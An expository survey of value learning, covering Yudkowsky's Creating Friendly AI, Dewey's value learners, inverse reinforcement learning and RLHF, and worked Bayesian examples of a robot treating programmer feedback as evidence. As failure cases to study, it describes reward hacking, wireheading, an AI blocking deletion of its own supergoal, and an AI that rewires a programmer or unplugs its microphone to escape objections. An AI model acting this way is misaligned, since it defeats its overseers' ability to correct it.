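# Learning Values from Programmer Feedback: Early Friendly AI, Value Learners, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and RLHF

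## The problem of teaching a machine its goals, and four answers to it

Value learning is the study of how a machine could work out what people want from what they say, approve of, choose and do. The obvious alternative is to write the goal down. That is easy for chess, because the rules define winning, but somewhere between hard and impossible for most of what people care about. Since about 2000, researchers have proposed ways around this difficulty, ranging from an essay on the design of benevolent machines to a training method for language models.

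Even simple tasks can be hard to specify for a machine. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The robot needs a score to aim for, computed from its sensor readings. It is not clear what formula over camera images would give a high score to a clean table and a low score to a table whose contents the robot has swept onto the floor. An engineer can write a rough version, but the robot will then often score well without doing what the engineer wanted. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivated their work with a related problem in driving. A driver wants several things at once, and it may be difficult to write down exactly how to trade one off against another.

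Murphy's (2024) book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the best-known extreme case, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A user rewards an agent for making as many paper clips as possible and forgets to add constraints such as not killing people. An optimal agent may then convert the whole world into a paper clip factory. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, made it a design requirement that nobody should have to tell an AI explicitly what to do in every possible situation. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight violently over which side of the road people should drive on. Both want fewer traffic accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI in charge of traffic there should direct cars to whichever side minimises accidents. The target the system ought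 to pursue is fewer accidents, and "keep right" is only somebody's description of how to achieve that, which may be wrong.

### A robot clears a desk

A small example introduces the standard concepts. A robot is clearing a programmer's desk. Most of the paper on it is rubbish, but some sheets have handwritten notes, and the robot has no rule about those. Let W be the hypothesis that throwing away handwritten notes is wrong. The robot initially assigns W a probability of 10 percent. Throwing a note away is worth +1 if W is false, because the desk gets clearer, and −5 if W is true. Keeping the note is worth 0 either way.

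Without any feedback, the expected value of throwing a note away is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is more than 0, so the robot throws the note away. If p is the probability of W, the expected value is 1 − 6p, which turns negative once p passes one sixth, or about 17 percent. Feedback therefore only has to raise p from 10 percent to just over 17 percent before the robot should stop throwing the note away.

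Now the robot picks up a note and the programmer says "No". Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence E:

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | not W) × P(not W)]

Suppose the programmer would object 90 percent of the time if W were true, and 10 percent of the time if it were false, because she sometimes misreads a sheet or is talking to somebody else. After her objection, the rule gives W a probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 percent. The expected value of throwing the note away falls to −2, so the robot should keep it. Her silence would also have been evidence, lowering the probability of W from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

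A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. After the programmer spoke, the best policy changed from throwing everything away to throwing away the printouts and keeping the notes.

The numbers +1, −5 and 0 are rewards. A reward function scores single states or actions, and the goal is to maximize the total over time. A utility function scores whole outcomes or histories, such as the entire afternoon's clearing. The difference matters if the desk holds two copies of the same note, because losing one is harmless but losing both is not. A utility function over the afternoon can express that directly, but a reward function that depends only on the sheet in the robot's gripper cannot. The fix is to make the reward also depend on which copies remain. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes a reward that depends only on the current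 state and action or on the latest change of state, although in general it will need to depend on more of the history.

A Markov decision process puts these pieces into one model. It has states (what lies on the desk and in the bin), actions (keep, throw away), probabilities for how each action changes the state (a sheet nearly always lands in the bin and now and then on the floor), and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the desk came to look as it does. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy in such a process, typically when the probabilities are unknown. The robot tries things, records the rewards, and shifts its policy towards what scored well. In symbols, it looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards from the starting state s₀:

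V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here a₀ is the first action, s₁ the state that follows it, and so on to the last step T.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent receives rewards. In the desk example, nothing supplies a reward of +1 or −5. The robot gets a word from the programmer and cannot observe whether W is true. One can treat W as a hidden part of the state, keep a running probability for it, and choose actions based on that probability. With a single yes-or-no hypothesis, the calculation fits on one line. Murphy calls the general case "wildly intractable", and practical systems use approximations.

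### Four answers, 2000 to 2017

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong. One of his reasons was that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the founding technical paper, followed at a machine learning conference at Stanford in the summer of 2000. It works out mathematically which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. The choice is necessary because, according to the abstract, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. The paper includes proofs and demonstrates the algorithms on simple problems.

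*Creating Friendly AI* is a design essay of nearly book length. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is the ability to learn what is right, and structure is whatever gives the AI the goal of learning it. He thought only the structural problem was unique to the field.

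He argued that, given a good enough structure, programmers might in theory supply the content just by answering the AI's questions about hypothetical scenarios and real decisions. The AI would generalise from the answers and ask about the reasons behind them. But he warned that the process could go wrong in several obvious ways unless the AI began with strong ideas about what to absorb and what not to. He also considered programmer error "nearly certain", so the architecture had to be able to recover from it. For this reason, the design treats a programmer's statement as evidence and not as a command.

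Ten years later, Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave a related idea a formal definition. Dewey objected that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Humans don't have that goal, so very capable agents of this type would often work at cross-purposes to people. The paper instead defines value learners, which assign probabilities to many possible utility functions and can learn and maximise any of them, provided the designers specify what counts as evidence. That condition is important because, in the desk example, somebody has to tell the robot that "No" is evidence about W at all, and how strong that evidence is.

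The fourth answer is a trained system. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to handle tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Using a person directly as the source of reward would have taken far too much of that person's time, since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they had people compare pairs of short video clips, fitted a reward function to the comparisons, and trained a policy on that function. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

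The four answers are hard to rank because they address different problems. Only the 2017 results show feedback from ordinary people shaping a complex behaviour, and they concern Atari games and simulated robots, where a bad reward estimate does little harm. The 2001 essay has no such results, but it addresses the case where the learner is more capable than its teachers and the teachers are wrong. Not all users of RLHF think of themselves as teaching values. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the practice as mostly maximising a model's performance on specific skills, with less attention to how well the model matches any particular set of values.

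The problem remains open in late 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the lead author of the 2017 paper, Patel (2026) summarises the aim as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He does not give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

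### What a feedback learner needs

Any system that learns its goals from people needs a target, a source of evidence, a model of the person giving the evidence, a way to generalise, and a rule for acting on what it has learned. The desk robot has a simple version of each. Its target depends on whether W is true, its evidence is the word "No", and its model of the programmer consists of the 90 and 10 percent figures. Such a model, called a "teacher model" here, gives the assumed probability that a person will give a certain piece of feedback, for each possible target.

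Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot can learn what a person wants from demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, praise, punishment and even being switched off, by treating each as a choice. To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what else the person could have chosen and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. A person who switches the robot off could have done nothing and let it carry on as planned, so the robot learns that she prefers it to stop. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with wanting the robot never to move at all, but somebody who wanted that would have said so. The state of a room is also evidence, since somebody had to line up the shoes at the entrance. By the same reasoning, a neat stack of notes under a paperweight should have raised the robot's probability for W before anybody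 spoke.

For the teacher model Jeon and colleagues use a formula common in psychology and economics. The probability that a person picks option c grows exponentially with the reward r(c) of what it leads to:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all the options c′)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the programmer can either stop the robot, which is worth 0, or let it throw the note away, which is worth −5 if W is true and +1 if W is false. With β = 1, she stops it 99 percent of the time if W is true and 27 percent of the time if W is false, so her "No" raises the probability of W from 10 percent to about 29 percent. With β = 0, she chooses at random, and the probability stays at 10 percent. With a very large β, one "No" raises it to nearly 100 percent. The earlier assumption, that she says "No" 90 percent of the time if W is true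 and 10 percent of the time if W is false, gave 50 percent. These probabilities differ only because the robot assumes different things about her.

Learning a reward function therefore depends heavily on an assumed model of how the person behaves, which cannot easily be tested using the feedback itself. IRL in its original form assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Christiano and colleagues used an exponential formula of the same family and added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

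The desk example helps the robot most with generalisation, because W is supplied in advance and covers all handwritten notes. A real "No" concerns one sheet of paper, and it might also apply to sticky notes, to a printout with a comment in the margin, or to nothing else. A robot that has merely copied "keep this sheet" has no guidance at a different desk. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bases its case for learning rewards on generalisation, in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Ng and Russell held that a reward function defines a task more briefly and robustly than a policy does, and carries over better to new situations.

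Even a reward function may not be enough. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values are rationally connected, so a machine could infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour, and that representing values as simple utility functions has obscured this. Once the programmer's notes are scanned, for example, the paper is safe to throw away if she keeps it for the information, but not if she keeps it because a friend wrote it. Yudkowsky's suggestion that the AI ask for reasons was meant to address much the same problem.

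The desk robot's rule for acting is to take the action with the highest expected value, so an objection changes its behaviour only if the objection is more than 1.8 times as likely when W is true as when W is false. Weaker evidence still changes the probability of W, but the robot throws the note in the bin anyway.

The robot could also ask before it acts. Suppose it shows the programmer each note, keeps the ones she objects to throwing away, and discards the rest. Under the assumption of 90 and 10 percent, the expected value per note is 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.76, compared with 0.4 for throwing notes away unasked. Asking is worthwhile as long as the trouble of answering counts for less than 0.36 on the same scale. The kind of feedback to ask for can depend on how much the robot already knows. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative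 early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

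## How Creating Friendly AI treats a programmer's statement as evidence

The robot in the desk example changed a probability after a single spoken "No". In 2001, Yudkowsky described much the same calculation for sentences a programmer types at a keyboard, which he called programmer affirmations. The AI treats an affirmation as evidence that its content is true, just as it would treat a camera image as evidence about what is in the room.

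Creating Friendly AI describes an AI with a single supergoal, a goal wanted for itself. The supergoal is Friendliness, which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. Every other goal is a subgoal, desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness. A young AI will miss many of these links. For example, it may not see why curiosity is useful, so the programmers type "curiosity leads to discoveries" and the AI acts on their word. The programmers can also comment on the supergoal directly by typing that some action X is Friendly or unFriendly.

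Because a statement is only evidence, the AI can disagree with it. The AI might think that a correction is probably wrong and rests on a factual error and an evolved bias. It might still go along with the correction because it is young, unsure of itself and able to fix mistakes later. Yudkowsky considered this normal thinking and a crucial part of cooperating with people.

### A hundred thousand possible worlds

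Suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that X is Friendly. To work out what a remark from the programmer should do to that belief, Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds and counted how often she would type each thing:

| | She types "X is Friendly" | She types "X is unFriendly" | She types nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

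If the programmer types "X is unFriendly", the AI must be in one of the 9,009 possible worlds where she types that. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10 to 99.90 percent. If she types "X is Friendly", the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90 to 99.86 percent. If she types nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises to 95.24 percent (17,991 out of 18,891), because in this model she is more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

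The same numbers apply to the desk example. Suppose X is throwing away handwritten notes. Then "X is unFriendly" is hypothesis W, which also started at 10 percent. One typed objection raises W to 99.90 percent, whereas the earlier likelihoods raised it to only 50 percent.

Almost all of this difference comes from one cell of the table. In the 90,000 worlds where X is Friendly, the programmer mistakenly objects in just 9, or 0.01 percent. How often she speaks up when something really is wrong matters much less. If she objected to 45 percent of unFriendly actions instead of 90 percent, her objection would still take W to 99.80 percent. Yudkowsky made this point himself: what matters is how little one would expect to hear the statement if it were false. Varying the rate of mistaken objections, and leaving the rest alone, gives very different results:

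| Chance of a mistaken objection | W after one objection |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.90% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 50.0% |

At 5 percent, there are 4,500 mistaken objections and 9,000 correct ones, so the remark that virtually settled the issue under the 2001 figure now has a one in three chance of being wrong. The desk robot would keep the note under either figure, since its threshold is only 17 percent. But if a clear desk had a value of +15 instead of +1, the threshold would be 75 percent, and the robot would keep the note under the 2001 figure but throw it away under the 5 percent figure.

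The 2017 paper implies the same 5 percent error rate, so the guess is not pessimistic. The paper allows for 10 percent random answers, and half of random answers to a two-way question are wrong.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had "pulled" his numbers "out of a hat", although he had chosen the proportions deliberately, and he wondered whether using quantitative probabilities was a good idea at all. In his second worked example, about whether curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI starts out 90 percent sure that it does not. The likelihoods are the same as in the first example but swapped, so a mistaken "it does" has a probability of 0.01 percent and a mistaken "it does not" has 1 percent. In both examples, the programmer is a hundred times less likely to be wrong when she contradicts the AI's initial belief than when she agrees with it. Yudkowsky gave no reason for this difference, and without it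 a single remark would be far less decisive.

The AI could try to measure the error rate instead of assuming it. By a common rule of thumb, if no mistakes turn up in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 Friendly actions without one mistaken objection. The AI would also need some other way of knowing that those actions were Friendly.

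The numbers in this example make silence count as evidence, which Yudkowsky called an unintended consequence. He described silence as a very slight indicator of consent. It lowers W from 10 percent to about 4.8 percent. The effect is weaker than in the earlier desk example, where silence lowered W to 1.2 percent, because here the programmer sometimes doesn't get around to commenting.

If the AI counted each silence as fresh evidence, these slight effects would add up, and six silences in a row would make it more confident that X is Friendly than an explicit approval would. This is reasonable only if the programmer was watching each time and judged X independently each time. If she has gone home, she will be silent whether or not X is Friendly, so her silence should not change the AI's confidence. A usable version would need to estimate whether she had seen the action, which the table omits.

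### Programmers who vouch for themselves

At first, the AI treats the programmers' typed sentences as evidence because the programmers type that their own statements are reliable. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular but thought it did no harm as long as the claim was true. The AI can also test the claim. If the programmers give 100 statements a probability of 95 percent each, and 95 of them turn out to be right, their claim to be reliable was correct.

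The circularity limits how much the AI can trust its programmers. If an unreliable programmer is as likely as a reliable one to type "I am reliable", the sentence is no evidence that she is reliable, however often she repeats it. Yudkowsky imagined a mature AI that scans the internet, learns about human nature, and concludes there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. After that, no affirmation from them can give the AI more than 99.8 percent confidence unless it finds another reason to trust them.

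For surprising claims, the limit is lower than that. Suppose an unreliable programmer objects half the time, whether or not throwing notes away is harmful. Of the 90,000 worlds in which it is harmless, 180 now contain an unreliable programmer, who objects in 90 of them. Adding the 9 ordinary mistakes gives about 99 false objections, and W only reaches 98.9 percent. A one-in-500 chance that the programmer is unreliable has made the AI about eleven times as likely to be wrong after hearing her objection.

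Yudkowsky argued that building trust directly into the code would only delay the problem, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually realise that the programmers had written the code too.

An AI that doubts its programmers also has to allow for its own errors, so doubt alone doesn't justify ignoring them. Yudkowsky hoped it would put the chance of ending up in a self-enclosed delusion above 2 percent, ten times its doubt about the programmers. He thought young AIs would have very little common sense, so they would do better to complain as much as possible and then follow the human decision. But this argument compares two error rates, so it favours the programmers only while the AI's judgement is worse than theirs.

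A worried programmer may be tempted to type "99 percent certain" when she is really 80 percent certain. If one in five of these statements turns out to be wrong, the AI will eventually treat her typed "99 percent" as meaning 80 percent. She then gains nothing by exaggerating, and she can no longer tell the AI when she really is 99 percent sure. Yudkowsky recommended saying something like "I really, really don't think you should do this!" instead. Extreme nervousness in a human is informative, and if the AI doesn't take it seriously, exaggerated numbers won't help.

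Honest mistakes and lies have very different effects. A programmer who is wrong about one question may still be right about how to detect errors, so the AI can use the methods she taught it to check her other statements. If the AI catches many honest mistakes, the result is what Yudkowsky called an embarrassing downgrade of the programmers' credibility, but not a disaster.

A lie could be the common cause of many statements. Suppose that five statements support the same conclusion and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about one in 3 million. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the programmers agreed on a false story, the chance that all five are wrong rises to at least one in 100.

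An AI that assigns a low probability to the programmers lying can note the possibility and continue its work. If it catches them in a lie about something basic, supported by further lies, then nearly everything they have told it may be worthless, including the methods it would use to detect lies and the assurance that they can be trusted. Yudkowsky called this an example of a philosophical crisis. The outcome depends on whether the AI has any information about its goals that it can regard as independent of the programmers who lied. He suggested in a footnote that his own essay might qualify, provided that the Singularity Institute was not involved in the deception.

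### How an affirmation becomes an ordinary belief

The AI is supposed to eventually stop relying on the programmers' word. Early on, the only justification for a subgoal may be the programmers' statement that it will eventually lead to Friendliness and that the AI is too young to understand why. As the AI gains experience, it can confirm, modify or reject the claim. It has absorbed the programmers' affirmation as a simple belief once it has confirmed the claim so well that their word no longer makes a significant difference.

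In the curiosity example, the AI starts out 10 percent confident that curiosity leads to discoveries, and the programmer's statement raises its confidence to 99.90 percent. The AI then explores. Suppose each success is three times as likely if this belief is true as if it is false. After nine independent successes, the AI would be more than 99.9 percent confident even without the programmer's statement.

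The AI also has to find out what the words refer to. Yudkowsky used the example of a rule against "obscuration", meaning anything that interferes with the programmers' view of what the AI is doing. The programmers label particular events as obscuration, and each label may force the AI to widen or sharpen its concept. The AI can also look for ambiguous cases and ask about them. Eventually, it should understand the rule so well that it would reinvent the rule if somebody deleted it.

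Absorption is easiest to picture for factual claims. The desk robot can learn from experience that the programmer spends an hour looking for a missing note. It is much less clear how it could learn from experience that her lost hour is a reason not to throw notes away, since most of what it knows about right and wrong comes from her. The answer depends on what her statements are evidence about. In the 2001 design, they are evidence about a target outside the AI, which its current goals only approximate.

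### Learning from failed actions

Besides programmers' statements, the AI can use the results of its own actions as evidence about its subgoals. If it does B because it expects B to lead to A, and A doesn't follow, that is evidence against the belief that B leads to A. Yudkowsky called this Bayesian reinforcement and thought it could do most of what pain and pleasure do in humans, without a separate signal for either.

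Creating Friendly AI gives the example of an AI left alone overnight with a camera, a microphone and a computer monitor. For some reason, it has the goal of producing a loud noise, which is worth 100. During a thunderstorm, it notices that flashes of light tend to come before loud noises, and that brighter flashes come before louder ones. It also knows that flashing the monitor makes the camera image brighter. It concludes with 80 percent confidence that flashes cause loud noises 95 percent of the time. Flashing the monitor therefore has an expected benefit of 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, against a penalty of only 1.

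The AI flashes the monitor, and no noise follows. Out of 100 possible worlds, its hypothesis was right and it would have heard a noise in 76, the hypothesis was right but the flash happened to fail in 4, and the hypothesis was wrong in 20. The silence rules out the first 76, leaving 24, so the AI's confidence drops to 4/24, or about 17 percent. The expected gain from another try is still positive, so it tries again. After a second failure, its confidence falls to 1 percent, the expected gain turns slightly negative, and the AI stops. Its confidence in the rival theory, that flashes and noises have a common cause, has risen from 20 to 99 percent.

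Yudkowsky contrasted this with a system in which desirability spreads by association. Such a system would come to treat flashes as desirable because they accompany noises, and would keep flashing the monitor even if it stayed quiet.

The speed at which the AI gives up follows from a simple formula. If the action never works when the hypothesis is false, and works with probability s when it is true, then

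odds after n failures = starting odds × (1 − s)ⁿ

For the monitor, the odds start at 4 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05. Failures therefore quickly discredit an action that should nearly always work.

Curiosity usually leads nowhere, so repeated failures might lead an AI to give it up. Yudkowsky's solution was for the programmers to affirm in advance, with 98 percent confidence, that curiosity leads to a discovery about once in a thousand tries and that the discovery is then very valuable. The starting odds are 49 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by only 0.999. The AI's confidence falls to 97 percent after 416 failures in a row, to 90 percent after 1,694, and to 1 percent after 8,483. If a discovery is worth 100,000 times the resources used in a try, the AI will keep exploring until its confidence falls to about 1 percent.

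By the same arithmetic, if the programmers mistakenly affirm a rule as having a rare but large payoff, the AI may follow it thousands of times before giving up. Rules of caution, which Yudkowsky treated in the same way, as behaviours that very rarely prevent an enormous loss, are even harder to correct. If the robot keeps every handwritten note because one in a thousand is irreplaceable, it never sees what would have happened if it had thrown them away. It would expect years without a disaster whether the rule is useful or pointless.

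He also thought Bayesian reinforcement was consistent under reflection, meaning that an AI would make the same decisions whether it considered only the next attempt or all the later ones as well. He wrote that he "can't be bothered to prove this" and promised to name anyone who sent him a proof or disproof.

The claim holds in simple cases where the AI needs only one success. Each failure makes the next attempt less promising, so if the first attempt isn't worthwhile, the later ones aren't either. The claim fails when a success can be repeated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a button always works and a 90 percent chance that it never does. Each success gains 5 units of value, and each press loses 1. A single press has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, so an AI that considers only the next press will never press the button. If it can press up to 100 times, the first press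 is worthwhile, because there is a 10 percent chance that it will reveal another 99 presses with a net gain of 4 each. Pressing once and continuing only if the button works has an expected value of about +39. Affirmed curiosity would partly fix this, since it gives the AI a reason to try things that don't look worthwhile on their own.

### What the design leaves open

The calculations update the probability of a hypothesis that the AI already has. They don't generate hypotheses, and the desk robot had W only because the example supplied it. For new hypotheses, Yudkowsky relied on a companion work about general intelligence. He expected that a system told of its failures would eventually form generalisations, such as the rule that fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein leads to unFriendliness, but he gave no procedure for finding them. Another generalisation from the same case might be that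 requests typed on a Tuesday are dangerous. Choosing between the two with Bayes' rule requires prior probabilities for both.

Yudkowsky also set the teacher model by hand, though he described ways the AI could improve it. If the programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can learn to distinguish what she meant to type from what she typed. It should normally let later statements override earlier ones, since she has probably noticed a mistake, but ask first if a small remark would overturn much of what she said before. He gave no method for estimating the 0.01 percent that the main result depends on, whereas later researchers fitted models of people to their observed behaviour.

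*Creating Friendly AI* gives no algorithm for the system as a whole and reports no experiment. It lacks an algorithm partly because Yudkowsky held that, as a rule, any form of thinking that can be mathematically formalised is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He counted Bayes' rule among the very few exceptions. The 2001 text shows that treating statements as evidence is coherent and has some attractive consequences, such as that programmers would gain nothing by exaggerating. It gives no evidence about whether a real system would learn anything useful from its programmers in this way.

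Yudkowsky later became a harsh critic of his early work, and wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he could not stand reading it. He had come to see intelligence as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He listed some ideas that sound sensible when one talks about goals but don't apply to such a process, including the idea of an AI realising that its goals aren't what its programmers meant to ask for. A process that steers towards fixed outcomes may learn from a programmer's objection that she disapproves, and then carry on as before. Her objection will change what it pursues only if the designers have built in a connection between her words and its goals.

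## What the programmer's statements are evidence about

Yudkowsky's term "external reference semantics" refers to the idea that an AI's current supergoals are hypotheses about an outside target and can therefore be wrong.

He motivated this with the example of an AI that has three supergoals and takes them to be correct by definition. A programmer wants to delete one of them. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it blocks the deletion, but only two if it allows it. Its current standards favor all three, so it blocks the deletion. Subgoals don't cause this problem. The AI that flashed its monitor to produce a loud noise had no reason to protect that subgoal once flashing stopped working, because flashing was only a means to the noise. External reference semantics similarly gives the AI a standard outside its current supergoals by which they can be wrong.

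### Three ways to hold a goal

Suppose the desk robot has a memory slot labelled "goal", containing the description "a clear desk, with the handwritten notes still on it". Yudkowsky distinguished three things such a system might be trying to achieve.

The robot might pursue whatever the slot contains. It can then succeed by overwriting the slot with "a desk", because the slot's contents will match the state of the world. This is wireheading, in which the robot gains control of the signal of success without achieving what the signal stands for.

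The robot might pursue the description itself. Overwriting the slot then no longer helps, since a messy desk still doesn't fit the original description. But this robot is too stable, because it will resist a programmer who wants to add "and leave the library books alone" as firmly as it resists tampering.

The robot might instead pursue an outside target that the description only approximates. Overwriting the slot doesn't change that target, so the robot has no reason to do it. The remark about library books is then evidence about what the target is.

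Yudkowsky compared this to beliefs about the sky. An AI can edit its concept of the sky from blue to green, but the sky stays blue, and the AI's predictions about camera images fail. An AI that convinced itself a hot stove was cool would get a similar correction. This kind of correction is weaker for goals. If the AI edits its concept of Friendliness, the only predictions that fail are those about what people will say and do, and a sufficiently powerful AI could change those too.

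Under external reference semantics, a plan can fail because it doesn't fit the current description of the target or because the description is wrong. If the plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description independently has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the plan has at least a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent chance of meeting the target. The chance may be higher because a plan can meet the target even when the description is wrong. If that happened in half of the cases where the description is wrong, the figure would be 86 percent.

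The extra factor usually makes no difference, because it scales the value of every plan equally and doesn't change their ranking. In an extreme case that Yudkowsky described in a footnote, an AI that gave its programmers' statements only a 1 percent chance of being right might behave exactly like one that gave them a 99 percent chance, because it had no other information about what its goals should be. He found this funny and alarming. Such an AI would look perfectly cooperative until it came across a rival source of goals.

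The factor does matter when an action affects what the AI will learn. Uncertainty about the target gives the AI a reason to accept correction. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI picks the right description 90 percent of the time if it asks the programmers and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. He also thought a single probability for the whole description was too crude, because some parts would have strong support, others would have little, and the AI would know of large gaps it couldn't yet fill.

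### Why the target is not a satisfied programmer

Yudkowsky wrote four short dialogues that begin the same way. A programmer tells an AI to "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI gets ready to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

If the AI takes its interpretation to be correct by definition, the programmer's protests are useless. The AI understands that he meant something else, but revising its goals would lead to fewer copies, so it keeps its current goals.

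An obvious patch is to make the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system the real goal. The AI then drops the copies, but says it will rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. He objects that the things he is satisfied with matter, not the satisfaction itself. The AI agrees that he dislikes this line of thought, but says the rewiring will soon make him like it.

The patch fails because it turns the programmer's objections from evidence into the target. If the desk robot's goal were to hear no objections, it could wait until the programmer went home or unplug its own microphone. Neither action would change whether throwing away handwritten notes is wrong, so neither would help a robot whose goal depends on the answer to that question.

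In the other two dialogues, the AI treats its goals as an attempt to capture what a sane programmer would want, and the programmer's later statements as better approximations than his earlier ones. It willingly agrees to change its plans. In one dialogue, however, it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. In the other, before acting, it compares the harm of a ten-second delay with the harm of obliterating the Midwest by mistake, and asks him whether he really meant copies. Only this second AI is safe to talk to, even though both have much the same idea of the target.

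### Probabilities that are not about anything

A designer could easily build something that only resembles external reference semantics by storing a number beside each supergoal, using the numbers to weight decisions, and adjusting them whenever certain events occur. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is equivalent to a system with several goals of different strengths. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. Whichever events adjust the numbers would become correct by definition, and the AI would again have a reason to rewire the programmers' brains.

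Arithmetic gives a partial test of whether the robot's numbers are genuine probabilities. The desk robot starts with a probability of 10 percent for W, the hypothesis that throwing away handwritten notes is wrong. With the original figures, the programmer has an 18 percent chance of saying "No", which would raise the probability of W to 50 percent, and an 82 percent chance of staying silent, which would lower it to about 1.2 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 10 percent, the same as the starting probability. If the robot's numbers are genuine probabilities, it can never expect an honest answer to raise or lower the probability of W on average. A rule that added 40 percentage points for each "No" and subtracted nothing for silence would fail the test, because it would raise the probability to 17.2 percent on average.

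But passing this test isn't enough, because the probability that the programmer will type "No" tomorrow also follows the rules of arithmetic, even though it is only a belief about typing. The AI has to learn that her words are about something other than her typing.

### Looking behind the keystrokes

Yudkowsky looked for cases in which the programmer's words differ from what she means. The corrected typing error "Fierndly" is the simplest, because to explain it the AI has to think of the programmer as a person who can mistype what she intends. Mistakes in her thinking come next, beginning with plain factual errors that later evidence has refuted. Eventually the AI should discuss philosophy with the programmers, form theories about how they reach their conclusions, and check those theories with them.

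An AI that treats the typed sentences as evidence of what lies behind them can also form expectations about cases nobody has mentioned. Yudkowsky's example is a traffic AI that pursues a target called "Travelness". The programmers type that it is Travelly to get vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour, then type the same for vehicle 4,384, and so on for thousands of vehicles, without ever giving a general rule. A falling refrigerator hits them all before they get to vehicle 4,145, so the AI has to decide for itself what is Travelly for that vehicle.

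The AI could infer the figure of 40 miles per hour in three ways. It could predict what the programmers would have typed, and assume that this was already true of Travelness before they typed it. It could look for the shortest description that fits all the statements so far, which is a rule about vehicles in general. Or it could infer that the programmers had such a rule in mind and were copying each statement from it.

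Even a weak expectation can be enough for the AI to act. If it assigns a 10 percent chance to Travelness being stable over time, and a 10 percent chance to the programmers having typed 40, it has 1 percent support for moving the vehicle, and it does so because nothing supports leaving it parked.

This also makes the AI very slightly independent of its programmers. If one of them types that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39 miles per hour, with a confidence of 0.001 percent, the AI will still think 40 is more likely. Yudkowsky thought that preventing such expectations altogether would require defining Travelness as whatever the programmers say, at the exact moment they say it. This brings back the problem of the satisfied programmer.

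Travelness partly solves the desk robot's problem with sticky notes, but it is an unusually easy case because its thousands of statements differ only in a serial number. Yudkowsky noted that a person who sees a large square of Cs with a single D will either take the D for an error or look for its cause. Suppose that vehicle 6,000 is an ambulance and the programmers type 60 miles per hour for it. An AI that looks only for a short description of the statements should suspect a typing error. To see that the exception makes sense, it has to know why the programmers want vehicles to travel at any particular speed.

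### Shapers and anchors

Yudkowsky called the causes behind people's moral judgements "shapers". He imagined somebody proposing that the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as everyone else's. Most listeners would reject this immediately because they see no reason for it. If the proposer said that treating such people as equals would make her miserable, they would answer that everybody's wishes matter equally. If she said that these people are responsible for 90 percent of all mime performances, she would be making a factual claim, which the listeners could check.

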